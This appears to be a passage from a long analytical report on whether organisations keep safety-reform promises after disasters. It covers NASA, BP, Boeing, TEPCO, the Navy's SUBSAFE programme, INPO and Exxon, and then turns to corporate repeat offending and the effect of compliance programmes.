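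Isaacman classified the flight as a Type A mishap, NASA's most serious category, and promised in NASA (2026) to ensure accountability "so situations like this never reoccur". He gave few details of what that would involve, but he said no crew will fly on Starliner until engineers understand and correct the technical causes, a condition that outsiders can check.

### BP: from Texas City to the Gulf of Mexico

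BP made two different promises after the Texas City refinery explosion of March 2005. In a settlement with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety regulator, it paid a fine of about $21 million and agreed to correct specific hazards there. It also promised a wider reform of how it managed safety. In January 2007, the Baker panel found that staff at all five of BP's American refineries tolerated "serious deviations from safe operating practices". BP accepted the panel's ten recommendations and appointed one of its members, Duane Wilson, to monitor progress. Tony Hayward, who became chief executive that year, said his priority was safe and reliable operations.

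According to OSHA, BP did not keep its narrower promise to correct the hazards covered by the settlement. When inspectors returned to Texas City in 2009, they cited 270 failures to correct those hazards and 439 new wilful violations. OSHA proposed fines of $87.4 million, then the largest in its history. BP disputed the findings and pointed to the more than $1 billion it had spent on the refinery. In August 2010 it agreed to pay $50.6 million over the uncorrected hazards.

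The settlement suggests that a promise needs more than specific terms to succeed. It covered physical equipment and a regulator could enforce it, yet four years later OSHA still judged much of the work undone. Enforcement did help in one respect, because inspectors came back and found the gaps, which they could not have done in the same way with a promise to value safety.

On April 20, 2010, six months after OSHA proposed the fines, gas from BP's Macondo well reached the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and exploded. Eleven people died, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for almost three months. The presidential commission that investigated the spill reported in January 2011 that BP and its contractors had made a series of decisions that saved time or money without properly weighing the added risk. On the night of the explosion, workers misread a pressure test that should have warned them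 the well was not sealed.

The refinery reforms could hardly have prevented the Macondo blowout, even if BP had carried out every one. The Baker panel's remit covered only BP's American refineries. A different part of the company was drilling the Macondo well, from a rig owned by the contractor Transocean with a mostly non-BP crew. BP's promise failed partly because the reforms did not cover its drilling operations.

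BP's leaders could still have applied the main lesson from its refineries to offshore drilling. In 2012 investigators from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board reported that BP and Transocean had focused too much on personal injuries and too little on process safety. The Baker panel had described a very similar mistake three years before the blowout. On the day of the blowout, executives from both companies were visiting the rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that caused anyone to miss work.

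The presidential commission on Macondo found serious faults not only at BP but also at Transocean and at Halliburton, which cemented the well. It also criticised the government's weak regulation of offshore drilling. If much of the industry drilled this way, BP's earlier promise explains less about why this well blew out.

### Boeing: from the 737 MAX to the door plug

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated it was too high. The Democratic staff of the House transportation committee concluded in September 2020 that Boeing had put production and cost ahead of safety and had withheld crucial information about MCAS from regulators, airlines and pilots.

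Boeing had already begun to reorganise. In 2019 its board set up a permanent safety committee, and the company changed its reporting lines so that engineers answered to the chief engineer rather than to the managers of individual aircraft programmes. It later appointed a chief aerospace safety officer. These changes resemble the design Hopkins recommends.

The legal settlement of January 2021 dealt with a narrower matter, a charge that Boeing had conspired to defraud the United States because two of its pilots had misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, about MCAS. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors suspended the charge for three years while Boeing met certain conditions. The company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines and victims' families. It also promised to strengthen its compliance programme so that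 staff would detect and prevent fraud, including deception of regulators, and to report to prosecutors on its progress. Prosecutors did not require a corporate monitor.

On January 5, 2024, two days before the three years were due to end, a panel called a door plug blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX over Oregon. Several people had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that factory workers had removed the plug for a repair and put it back without the four bolts that secured it. Nobody had recorded the removal, so no inspector knew to check. In June 2025 the safety board blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and supervision of those workers, and found that the company had long known staff did not reliably follow the procedure for removing parts.

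Better evidence on Boeing's promise comes from an expert panel that Congress ordered the FAA to convene after the MAX crashes. The panel spent about a year reviewing documents and interviewing more than 250 people, and did most of its work before the door-plug failure. Its February 2024 report described a "disconnect" between how Boeing's senior managers and other staff saw the safety culture. Boeing had introduced a formal safety management system, but many employees didn't understand how it applied to them. It had also reorganised the engineers who act on the FAA's behalf, which made interference by managers less likely, but the panel still saw opportunities for retaliation.

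These are mostly faults in measures Boeing had adopted. The Department of Justice went further in May 2024 and told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce the compliance programme it had promised. Boeing replied that it had honoured the terms, and no trial has tested whether it did.

Whether the door-plug failure was a repeat is debatable. The MAX crashes began with a flawed design and information concealed from a regulator, while the door-plug failure began with a badly controlled job on the factory floor. Boeing could have reported honestly to the FAA and still left out the bolts. But the House staff had identified production pressure as a cause of the first failure, and the FAA acted on the same concern after the second by capping 737 production. The deferred prosecution agreement dealt with fraud, not with how fast Boeing built aircraft.

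Boeing agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty in the criminal case, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December. Prosecutors and Boeing then negotiated a non-prosecution agreement. The company committed about $1.1 billion to fines, compensation and safety improvements, and agreed to hire a compliance consultant instead of accepting an independent monitor. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, saying he disagreed with the government that dismissal served the public interest but lacked the power to refuse it. Relatives of the victims asked a federal appeals court to overturn the dismissal.

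Boeing continues to report cultural progress. In the *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025), the company's safety chief expresses confidence that Boeing is on the right path. After the Starliner findings, Boeing told reporters that it had made "significant cultural changes" in that programme. Both statements come from Boeing itself, and outsiders have had little time to check them.

### TEPCO: from false records to Fukushima and after

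In August 2002 Japan's nuclear regulator announced that TEPCO had falsified inspection records at its nuclear plants for years, often to hide cracks in reactor parts. An inspector who had worked for General Electric had told the government about the falsification two years earlier, and officials had passed his name to TEPCO. The company's president and chairman resigned, and by April 2003 all 17 of its reactors were shut down for checks.

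TEPCO promised a culture in which staff would not act dishonestly and systems that would prevent dishonesty. It set up an ethics committee and a reporting line and revised its rules on quality. In 2007, after the regulator ordered power companies to search their records, TEPCO disclosed many more falsifications. One concerned an uncontrolled nuclear reaction in 1978 that it had hidden for almost 30 years. Most of these cases predated the promise, so they are little evidence of whether it failed, but they show that TEPCO's first confession was incomplete.

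On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Three years earlier, the company's engineers had calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, well above the ground the reactors stood on. Managers asked an engineering society to study the question further and didn't build a sea wall in the meantime. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made. It blamed TEPCO, the regulators and the government, and found that the regulators had come to serve the industry they oversaw.

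TEPCO's reforms after 2002 dealt mainly with misconduct, but even fully honest inspection records would not have prevented the tsunami flooding. For that, TEPCO had to decide how to respond to a warning that was uncertain and expensive to act on. In both the earlier misconduct and the tsunami decision, though, staff had information that might have forced reactors to close, and the company didn't act on it openly. TEPCO's reform team admitted in 2012 that the company had feared stronger safety measures would provoke lawsuits and public anxiety.

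TEPCO then made a second, broader promise in its 2013 nuclear safety reform plan. It engaged a committee of outsiders under Dale Klein, a former head of the American nuclear regulator, to monitor the work. The next failure occurred at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the largest nuclear plant in the world. In September 2020 an employee used a colleague's identity card to enter a control room. Inspectors then found that intruder detectors at several places on the site had been broken for long periods without adequate substitutes.

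Japan's new regulator, created after Fukushima, put the detector failures in its most serious category. In April 2021 it barred TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, which prevented a restart. TEPCO's investigation that September found that staff had underestimated the risk, managers hadn't known what was happening on site, and the organisation had been poor at correcting itself. Its 2013 plan was meant to fix similar weaknesses. TEPCO had also simply failed to meet its existing duty to keep the site secure.

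The regulator lifted the ban in December 2023, after further inspections satisfied it that TEPCO had improved. For 32 months, TEPCO had been unable to restart its most valuable plant without the regulator's approval. The ban gave managers a much stronger reason to fix the detectors than either of the company's earlier promises had, but this doesn't show how long the improvement will last.

### What these histories cannot show

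All four organisations are famous partly because they failed again, so their histories can't show how often promises fail. Suppose 100 organisations promise to reform after a major accident. Without reform, each would have another major accident every ten years on average. Half carry out reforms that halve this risk, and the rest change nothing.

| Over the next ten years | Fail again | Don't fail again |
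|---|---|---|
| 50 that halved their risk | 20 | 30 |
| 50 that changed nothing | 32 | 18 |

A writer who collects the repeat failures will find about 52 organisations, 20 of which carried out a reform that worked. An inquiry into any of those 20 can truthfully report that the organisation promised to change, kept its promise and had another accident. The 30 organisations that reformed successfully and had no further accident are unlikely to get an inquiry.

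The Columbia board relied on the sociologist Barry Turner, who studied 85 accidents and disasters and found that people had ignored or misread warnings before each one. Turner's evidence, like Rasmussen's on drift, came from disasters, so it can't show how often organisations ignore warnings and no disaster follows.

Hindsight makes it harder to judge an organisation's culture after an accident, because investigators know which warning mattered. The Columbia board recognised this and tried to reconstruct how each foam strike had looked to engineers at the time. It noted that NASA had grounded shuttles, sometimes for months, over faulty wiring and cracked metal parts that seemed more threatening than foam. The same managers, working in the same culture, made those cautious decisions. If a wiring fault had destroyed Columbia, investigators might well have asked why NASA had spent so much time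 on foam.

Investigators' own theories can also affect what they find. According to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), Diane Vaughan largely wrote the chapter in which the board compared the two accidents. She had developed the idea of the normalisation of deviance from studying Challenger, so the chapter isn't an independent test of her theory, although the records she cited are real and she may have been the best person to write it.

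The parliamentary commission on the Fukushima disaster thought that TEPCO should have foreseen it. Japanese courts nevertheless acquitted former executives of criminal negligence, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals in 2025, because the judges weren't convinced that the tsunami estimate had been reliable enough for the executives to foresee such a wave. Both conclusions may be reasonable, since a criminal trial requires more proof than an inquiry does.

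Assessments written before the second failure are more trustworthy, because the people who wrote them didn't know what was coming. Congress's auditors criticised NASA's safety funding in 1990, and a team commissioned by NASA warned in 1999 that the shuttle programme was using past success to justify greater risk. OSHA cited BP's uncorrected hazards before Macondo. But people easily remember the warnings that came true and forget the reassurances. In 1996 NASA's safety panel reviewed the contract that shifted much work to private industry and concluded that it had not created unacceptable risks.

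These histories are better evidence that organisations broke their promises than that the reforms they did carry out had no effect. Anyone can check whether NASA's safety office had its own funding, or whether TEPCO's detectors worked, without knowing what happened next. Showing that NASA's other reforms achieved nothing would require knowing how soon it would have lost another shuttle without them.

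## Organisations that reformed and did not fail again

Investigators write long reports on organisations that fail again, but far fewer people study the ones that don't. Three of the better-studied reforms are those of the US Navy's submarine force after the loss of the Thresher, the American nuclear power industry after Three Mile Island, and Exxon after the Exxon Valdez oil spill. The Navy has the best record of the three. The other two later had serious failures, which help to show what their reforms could and couldn't do.

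### What the Navy did after Thresher

On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the north-eastern United States, killing all 129 people on board. Investigators concluded that a pipe joint had probably failed and let seawater into the engine room. Spray short-circuited electrical equipment and the reactor shut down. The crew tried to surface by blowing air into the ballast tanks, but moisture in the air system froze and blocked the flow.

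During Thresher's last shipyard visit, inspectors tested 145 of its roughly 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to sea pressure, on condition that the tests didn't delay the ship. They found that 14 per cent were substandard. At that rate more than 400 of the submarine's joints were suspect, but the Navy let it sail. Leveson (2011) recounts in *Engineering a Safer World* that investigators also found poor specifications, poor maintenance and missing records of work.

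The Navy created its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, 54 days after the accident and issued the detailed requirements that December. SUBSAFE covers only keeping the sea out of the submarine and getting it back to the surface if the sea gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons, the reactor and everyday injuries. Leveson, a safety engineer, thinks this narrow focus makes the extra rigour easier to accept. BP's refineries, by contrast, struggled with too many initiatives at once.

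### How certification works

Senior officials must certify a new or overhauled submarine before it can operate without restrictions. They rely on what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, meaning records of observations, measurements or tests that someone else can verify. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, who was responsible for SUBSAFE's technical requirements, told Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) that officials have no basis for certification without such evidence, however well people did the work. Estimates of the probability of an accident don't qualify as objective quality evidence, because people usually can't verify them.

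The same rule applies to repairs. Anyone who opens a certified system must sign for the work and produce new evidence that it meets the standard. Boeing's factory had no effective rule like this when workers removed the door plug without recording it.

SUBSAFE also divides authority among three groups. Programme managers are responsible for cost and schedule but can choose only among designs that an independent technical authority has approved. A separate safety office audits both. According to Sullivan, any of the three can halt certification until a problem is resolved. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board contrasted this with NASA, where the shuttle programme controlled both engineering and safety, and managers could waive requirements more easily.

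The audit teams have 20 to 30 members, about four-fifths of whom come from other SUBSAFE sites. They learn from the shipyard they audit and later have their own work audited. Headquarters is audited too. When a significant problem arises, the people responsible must send headquarters a first report, including the apparent cause, within 24 hours.

Yearly training is the part of SUBSAFE that most resembles a culture campaign. Everyone at headquarters who does SUBSAFE work attends, from apprentices to admirals. They watch a video about Thresher and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, and the trainers remind them that people were dying as it happened. Reason (1997) observed that accidents often make organisations take safety seriously only briefly, and argued that shared practices shape an organisation's culture. SUBSAFE repeats the emotional appeal every year,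 but it also requires signatures, tests and audits between training sessions.

### The record, with and without Scorpion

No SUBSAFE-certified submarine had been lost as of April 2026, according to DVIDS (2026), the American military's media service. The submarine Scorpion sank in May 1968 with 99 men on board, but the Navy doesn't count that loss against SUBSAFE because it had never certified Scorpion.

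According to Leveson, Scorpion was due for a major overhaul in 1967, but the Navy's most senior officer allowed a shorter one and postponed the SUBSAFE inspections. The Cold War had made the Navy eager to get submarines back to sea, and SUBSAFE's higher standards had slowed overhauls by leaving seawater pipes and other critical parts in short supply. Leveson considers an explosion of one of Scorpion's own torpedoes the most likely cause of the loss, and Sullivan testified that SUBSAFE would not have prevented it.

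Leaving Scorpion out is reasonable when judging whether certification works. But its loss counts against the Navy's commitment, because the Navy postponed the requirements to save time four years after issuing them. In the same way, a company could claim a perfect record for a new safety rule after exempting its busiest plant.

Even with Scorpion included, luck is a poor explanation for the improvement. The Navy usually compares SUBSAFE's record with the years from 1915 to 1963, when it lost a submarine outside combat about every three years. That comparison overstates the programme's effect because many of those boats were primitive. Between 1945 and 1963 the Navy lost three submarines (Cochino, Stickleback and Thresher). If Thresher is excluded because its loss prompted the reform, the rate was one loss every nine years. At that rate the Navy would have lost about seven submarines in the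 following 63 years, and the chance of losing no more than one would have been below 1 per cent.

This calculation shows that American submarines became safer, but not that SUBSAFE was the reason. Cochino sank after battery explosions and a fire, and Stickleback after another ship rammed it, so Thresher was the only one of the three lost to the kind of flooding that SUBSAFE mainly addresses. Britain, with a smaller fleet, hasn't lost a submarine at sea since 1951, twelve years before SUBSAFE began.

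Collisions provide more direct evidence. In January 2005 the submarine San Francisco ran head-on into an underwater mountain. The impact killed one sailor and wrecked the bow, but the pressure hull held, and the emergency system for blowing the ballast tanks, which had failed on Thresher, worked. The submarine returned to port under its own power. EB Landing's *Lessons from the Loss of the USS Thresher (SSN 593)* (2022), published by a submarine builder, lists two more certified submarines that survived serious collisions. These accidents tested what the Navy certifies, but certification did not prevent the collisions.

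### How SUBSAFE slipped

By the mid-1980s SUBSAFE had weakened. Sullivan told Congress that a senior review group found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success", and that people had begun to treat standards as goals. The Navy had been auditing individual submarines but not the shipyards and offices that worked on them. In 1985 it made the safety office independent, and after 1986 it began auditing all levels of the organisation every two years.

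No certified submarine had sunk in the two decades before the Navy's review of SUBSAFE, so anyone judging the programme by its losses would have thought it was in good order. The Navy found the decay because it checked for it. Rasmussen's theory of drift predicts this kind of decline, but SUBSAFE's recovery suggests that an organisation can reverse it without a disaster of its own. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 did, however, add urgency to the review.

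The Navy took much longer to find a different weakness, falsified tests of submarine steel. Elaine Thomas, the head metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, faked strength and toughness results for 32 years, according to the Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022). The fake results covered more than 240 batches of steel, about half of what the foundry cast for the Navy, and the castings went to 30 submarines. In 2017 a laboratory employee noticed altered records. The foundry's owner, Bradken, told the Navy about the discrepancies but then misleadingly suggested that they weren't fraud. Bradken admitted this in the settlement reported in the Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020).

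A system that relies only on documents is vulnerable to false ones. The Navy's checks on its main supplier of steel castings for submarines missed the fraud for three decades. None of the submarines sank, perhaps because their designers had left wide safety margins or because no collision hit the weakest steel hard enough.

Comparing submarines with the rest of the Navy is a rough test of whether a general culture of safety explains SUBSAFE's record. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, the Navy had 16 major aircraft mishaps and 11 major incidents involving ships at sea, both the highest in a decade, according to WVTF's *Navy hits 10-year high for accidents on ships and in the air* (2026). Submariners also face hazards that SUBSAFE doesn't cover. In 2024, a sailor on the submarine Helena died after touching a live electrical panel that crew members had improperly returned to service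 (Davis, *Tag, You're It*). One death isn't enough to estimate a rate, and the submarine force may have a stronger culture than the rest of the Navy, but the Navy's exceptional record is for the one hazard that SUBSAFE certifies against.

### Inspection by rivals

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident caused no immediate deaths, but power companies concluded that a disaster at any one plant could ruin them all. That year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

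An INPO inspection team has about 20 members, some employed by INPO and others on loan from power companies. When the Oil & Gas Journal described the system after the Macondo blowout, an inspection lasted five or six weeks and each of the 66 US nuclear sites had one every two years. INPO grades every plant and presents the grades at a conference of chief executives, so an executive whose plant does badly is embarrassed in front of the people whose opinion probably matters most to him. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that the industry's collective insurer takes the grade into account, so a poor one may also cost his company money.

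INPO has no legal power to close a plant, but in its first 15 years it persuaded some companies to shut plants down or delay opening them, according to World Nuclear News. But Rees describes how INPO spent years pressing Philadelphia Electric to improve its Peach Bottom plant, with little result. In 1987 the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), closed the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told Philadelphia Electric's board that the company's recovery plan was inadequate, and its top executives left. Rees concluded that peer pressure worked partly because a regulator stood behind it. When oil companies considered copying INPO after Macondo, William Reilly, who co-chaired the presidential commission, said a new body would have to supplement strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

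In 1980, American nuclear plants produced a little under 60 per cent of the electricity they could have produced by running constantly, and each reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year. By the early 2000s, the plants produced about 90 per cent and averaged less than one such shutdown per reactor a year. Frequent shutdowns suggest trouble with equipment or operators, so the drop is better evidence of improvement than the absence of another meltdown.

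INPO does not deserve all the credit for the improvement. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, owners closed some of their worst reactors, and competition in electricity markets later gave owners more reason to keep the rest running without interruption. Every American nuclear power company joined INPO, so there is no domestic comparison group. INPO also keeps its plant reports confidential, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether its grades predict trouble.

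### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick was holding back the pressure.

Staff had been finding rust and dried acid for years without tracing the source. In late 2001 the NRC had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year, but the owner, FirstEnergy, persuaded the agency to wait until February. An NRC task force later concluded that the plant, the nuclear industry and the NRC had failed to follow up on earlier experience with such leaks. In 2006 FirstEnergy acknowledged that employees had knowingly misled the regulator.

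Davis-Besse had also temporarily lost the water supply to its steam generators in 1985, in one of the most serious American incidents since Three Mile Island. It then reformed and gained a good reputation. The corrosion discovered in 2002 was therefore arguably a repeat failure by one plant within an industry that had greatly improved, and INPO's inspections hadn't prevented it. The NRC's performance indicators for the plant had also looked good, because they tracked events such as unplanned shutdowns, which a slowly corroding lid doesn't cause until it is nearly too late.

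### Exxon's management system

The tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. In the early 1990s Exxon introduced its Operations Integrity Management System across the company, whereas BP's reforms after Texas City did not cover its drilling. Exxon's system has 11 elements, including risk assessment, maintenance, contractors and emergency planning. Each site must meet written expectations for every element, and teams that include people from elsewhere in the company check whether it does.

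Exxon gained a reputation as the most disciplined of the big oil companies. Admirers pointed to its 2006 decision to abandon Blackbeard, a very deep well in the Gulf of Mexico, because continuing looked too dangerous, even though it had already spent more than $180 million. Another company later drilled the same well deeper without a blowout, so nobody knows whether Exxon avoided an accident. But the decision showed that Exxon's people could stop an expensive job.

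The system didn't work as well everywhere. In September 1998 an explosion at a gas plant run by Exxon's subsidiary Esso in Longford, Australia, killed two workers and cut off most of Victoria's gas supply for about two weeks. Earlier that year an assessment team had reported that Esso's staff used the management system extensively and understood it well. The royal commission on the explosion found that the administration of the system had become detached from field operations. Esso had planned a hazard study of the part of the plant that failed but never carried it out, and its operators didn't understand the danger of letting hot liquid into equipment that had become extremely cold.

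In February 2015, an explosion at Exxon's refinery in Torrance, California, caused minor injuries to four workers. Workers had put a unit on standby for repairs, and flammable vapour flowed through it into a pollution-control device, which ignited the vapour. Debris weighing about 40 tons narrowly missed equipment containing hydrofluoric acid, which could have killed or injured people nearby if released. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that managers had reused a 2012 exemption from normal procedure without properly checking that its safeguards would still work. Departures from procedure often become normal when, as with this exemption, the first use causes no accident.

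Exxon hasn't had another tanker spill on the scale of Valdez, but Congress also began requiring double hulls on tankers in 1990. Exxon's promise covered all of its operations, so on a broad reading, Longford and Torrance are both failures.

### Four differences from the organisations that failed again

| | Who could stop work | Who checked | What they checked | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
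| SUBSAFE | Programme manager, technical authority or safety office | Safety office and peers from other sites | Verifiable evidence on critical parts | Since 1963, with a major repair in the 1980s |
| Nuclear plants under INPO | Plant owners, or the NRC by order | INPO, rival companies and the NRC | How well each plant ran | Since 1979 |
| Exxon | Its own managers | Mostly people from inside Exxon | Compliance with the management system | Since the early 1990s |
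| NASA after Challenger | Programme managers | Safety staff who depended on the programmes for funds | Whether anomalies fell within past experience | Budget cuts weakened it within about a decade |
| BP after Texas City | Managers under pressure to cut costs | Federal inspectors and a member of the Baker panel | Refinery hazards, but mainly injuries offshore | Three years from the panel's report to Macondo |

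The biggest difference between SUBSAFE and NASA is that the Navy's safety office can block a submarine's certification by withholding its agreement, whereas NASA's safety officers deferred to the shuttle programme. NASA's leaders knew about the Navy's arrangement. *NNBE Progress Report 2* (2003) describes a NASA team's close study of SUBSAFE between July and December 2002. Columbia broke up six weeks after the team's interim report, too soon for the agency to have changed much.

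Launch failure rates also provide some evidence for independent checking. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board cited the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit body that verifies Air Force rockets before launch and faces no cost or schedule pressure. Rockets launched with that verification failed 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial launches. But the two groups may have differed in their rockets, budgets and tolerance for risk, so verification probably explains only part of the gap.

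What assessors examine matters as much as who they are. Esso passed an assessment that tested whether staff used the management system, and Davis-Besse did well on indicators that didn't measure corrosion. SUBSAFE requires test results for the parts that keep water out, which is a more direct check on the hazard, but Bradken's metallurgist got around it by falsifying results.

Funding is harder to compare. The Columbia board described SUBSAFE as relatively immune to budget pressures, but two months later Sullivan told Congress that mandated staff cuts worried him about the Navy's ability to oversee submarine construction and maintenance. Pressure for speed also continues. *USS Thresher Legacy with Model Dedication* (Myles, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the Navy office that supervises shipbuilding at Newport News warned its staff against complacency as they worked to "support the pace needed".

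The Navy has protected its safety programmes partly by making them hard for one leader to abandon. It writes the requirements of SUBSAFE, its submarine safety programme, into contracts and manuals, and the director of its separate naval reactors programme serves at least eight years. NASA signed a culture-change contract after the Columbia accident, but the contract ended within months of the administrator's departure.

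Boeing only partly fits the pattern. It had made its engineers more independent of programme managers before the door-plug failure, but that change didn't apply to the factory workers who removed the plug. SUBSAFE's rules cover a critical part at every stage, from the design office through the supplier and the shipyard to the crew. Independence may therefore help only where it covers every stage.

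### Other reasons for a good record

The Columbia board chose SUBSAFE as a model because of its record, so hindsight can distort this comparison too. Leveson also presents SUBSAFE as an example of the principles her book recommends, and she thanks three Navy insiders for much of her information. The insiders probably describe the rules accurately, but they aren't neutral judges of why the rules worked.

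Some organisations also have good safety records by luck. Of 100 organisations that average one major accident a decade and never reform, about 14 will go 20 years without one, and a researcher could mistake them for successful reformers. Luck is a much more plausible explanation for a record like Exxon's with tankers than for the Navy's with submarines.

Engineering is a more serious rival explanation for the Navy's record. After Thresher, the Navy improved the system for blowing ballast tanks and fitted controls that let the crew shut off flooding pipes from a central panel. *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026) argues that the most effective way to prevent accidents is to use design to eliminate hazards or make them much less likely. A better ballast system protects even a complacent crew. Airlines also became far safer over the same decades. American aviation had 18 crashes in 1955, while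 US carriers had one major accident in 2010, according to MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*.

The Navy's redesign and its certification rules also depend on each other, since a new valve helps only if someone installs it correctly and keeps it working. The Navy introduced both on the same submarines at about the same time, so no one can tell from its record how many lives each one saved. The effect of playing the recording of a collapsing hull every year is even harder to isolate, because the Navy has never tried it without the audits.

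## Repeat offending by companies and the effect of compliance programmes

Researchers can study thousands of cases of corporate crime, compared with only a few famous accidents. An American company that breaks the law often promises prosecutors that it will reform, and courts and agencies keep records of whether it was caught again. Researchers can therefore count repeat offenders and compare companies that have compliance programmes with those that don't. Most of the offences are fraud, bribery, price-fixing or breaches of safety and environmental rules, so the results are only indirect evidence about explosions and plane crashes.

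### What a company promises in a settlement

Under a deferred prosecution agreement such as Boeing's, a prosecutor suspends a criminal charge, usually for about three years. Under a non-prosecution agreement, the prosecutor files no charge. Either way, the company typically admits the facts, pays a penalty and promises to improve its compliance programme. The prosecutor drops the matter if the company keeps its promises, but otherwise can prosecute it after it has already admitted the facts. Lisa Monaco, then the second most senior official in the US Justice Department, said in *Speech by Deputy Attorney General Monaco on Corporate Criminal Enforcement* (2021) that the purpose is to give companies a break in return for "their promise to fix what ails them".

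Judges sentence convicted companies under U.S. Sentencing Commission guidelines that took effect in 1991. The Commission describes the philosophy behind them as "carrot and stick". A judge sets a base fine that reflects the seriousness of the crime, then multiplies it according to a culpability score. The score starts at 5, rises if senior managers took part or the company has a recent record of similar offences, and falls if the company cooperated. An effective compliance programme takes off 3 points. With a base fine of $10 million, cutting the score from 5 to 2 lowers the fine from between $10 million and $20 million to between $4 million and $8 million.

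In 2022 the commission reported that judges had given this credit to only 11 of the 4,946 organisations sentenced since 1992. More than 11 companies may have had good programmes, because a company whose programme prevented a crime never came before a judge, but the figure still makes the incentive look small. Arlen (2012) argues that the guidelines fail to achieve their aim. A company that searches hard for crimes will find some that nobody else would have discovered, and a discount on the fine may not make up for that.

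In *Drifting Down the Dnieper with Prince Potemkin*, the law professor Frank Bowman finds little evidence that having a programme significantly affects whether prosecutors bring a charge, though a programme could matter more at this earlier stage.

Prosecutors who don't trust a company's promise can require a corporate monitor. The company usually proposes candidates and pays the one prosecutors accept. The monitor interviews staff, tests controls, recommends changes and reports on progress, often for two or three years. The reports normally stay confidential. In 2017 a federal appeals court kept a monitor's report on the bank HSBC sealed, although HSBC had admitted serious failures to prevent money laundering by drug cartels.

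### How many companies offend again

Monaco's office examined the Justice Department's recent settlements and convictions. She reported that 10 to 20 per cent of the significant corporate cases involved a company that had resolved an earlier case with the department.

This figure is a share of cases, and the share of companies that reoffend could be quite different. Suppose prosecutors resolve 1,000 cases, 150 of them against companies with an earlier case on the list. The other 850 are first cases, so there are 850 companies. If each repeat offender had one further case, 150 companies reoffended, or 18 per cent. If each had three further cases, 50 companies reoffended, or 6 per cent.

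Independent counts of repeat offending vary widely. For a book published in 1949, the criminologist Edwin Sutherland searched the histories of 70 of the largest American corporations for decisions against them by courts and agencies. He found 980, and nearly every company had at least two. Marshall Clinard and Peter Yeager (1980) studied federal actions against 477 large manufacturers over two years. About 60 per cent of the manufacturers faced at least one action, but 38 companies accounted for half of the violations. *Corporate Crime and Punishment* (Dorothy Lund and Natasha Sarin, 2021) found that repeat offending by public companies was rising, and that the repeat offenders were much larger than other offenders and paid smaller fines relative to their size.

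Company size alone could produce much of this pattern. Suppose that every group of 1,000 employees, in any company, has a one in 1,000 chance each year of committing a crime that prosecutors detect. A company with 2,000 employees then has a 0.6 per cent chance of another case within three years of a settlement. A company with 200,000 employees has a 45 per cent chance, though its staff are no more dishonest. A fair comparison would adjust for the number of employees and the kind of business.

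Detection is a bigger problem, because researchers can count only the offences that somebody catches. Parker and Nielsen (2006), in *Do Businesses Take Compliance Systems Seriously?*, quote figures from the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, which in a single year received 48,724 complaints and inquiries, investigated 634 and took 20 to court. A company could offend many times under such a system and keep a clean record. A settlement also makes detection more likely, since the company has usually promised to report new offences and may have a monitor on site. Its recorded offences could therefore rise even if it offends less often.

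The date of a guilty plea can also mislead, because the offence may have ended years earlier. In 2011 the tyre maker Bridgestone pleaded guilty to price-fixing and bribery in its sales of industrial hoses. The Justice Department required it to repair its anti-bribery programme but not its programme against price-fixing. In 2014 Bridgestone pleaded guilty again, this time to fixing the prices of car parts. The second conspiracy had ended in 2008, three years before the first plea, and Bridgestone had concealed it from prosecutors. A better programme in 2011 could not have prevented it, so the second plea does not prove that the department had asked for the wrong reform.

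### How prosecutors treat repeat offenders

Monaco gave the example of a company that prosecutors investigate over antitrust, then tax, then sanctions within a few years. Under a narrow definition of recurrence, this company has never repeated an offence. She told prosecutors to consider a company's whole criminal, civil and regulatory record, because she thought it showed how committed the company was to obeying the law. Her approach is close to the broad definition of recurrence, but does not require proof that the offences share an organisational cause.

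The U.S. Chamber of Commerce Institute for Legal Reform (2022) complained that the new policies did not appear to be supported by data. The Institute lobbies for companies, so it has an interest in the matter, but Monaco did not say in her speech which companies or years her estimate covered.

In September 2022 Monaco went further and said the department would make it harder for companies to get settlements that defer or waive prosecution. Companies that reported their own crimes and cooperated would not have to plead guilty, according to the NCJA, an association of criminal-justice officials. That December the engineering company ABB settled its third foreign-bribery case since 2004 and still got a deferred prosecution agreement.

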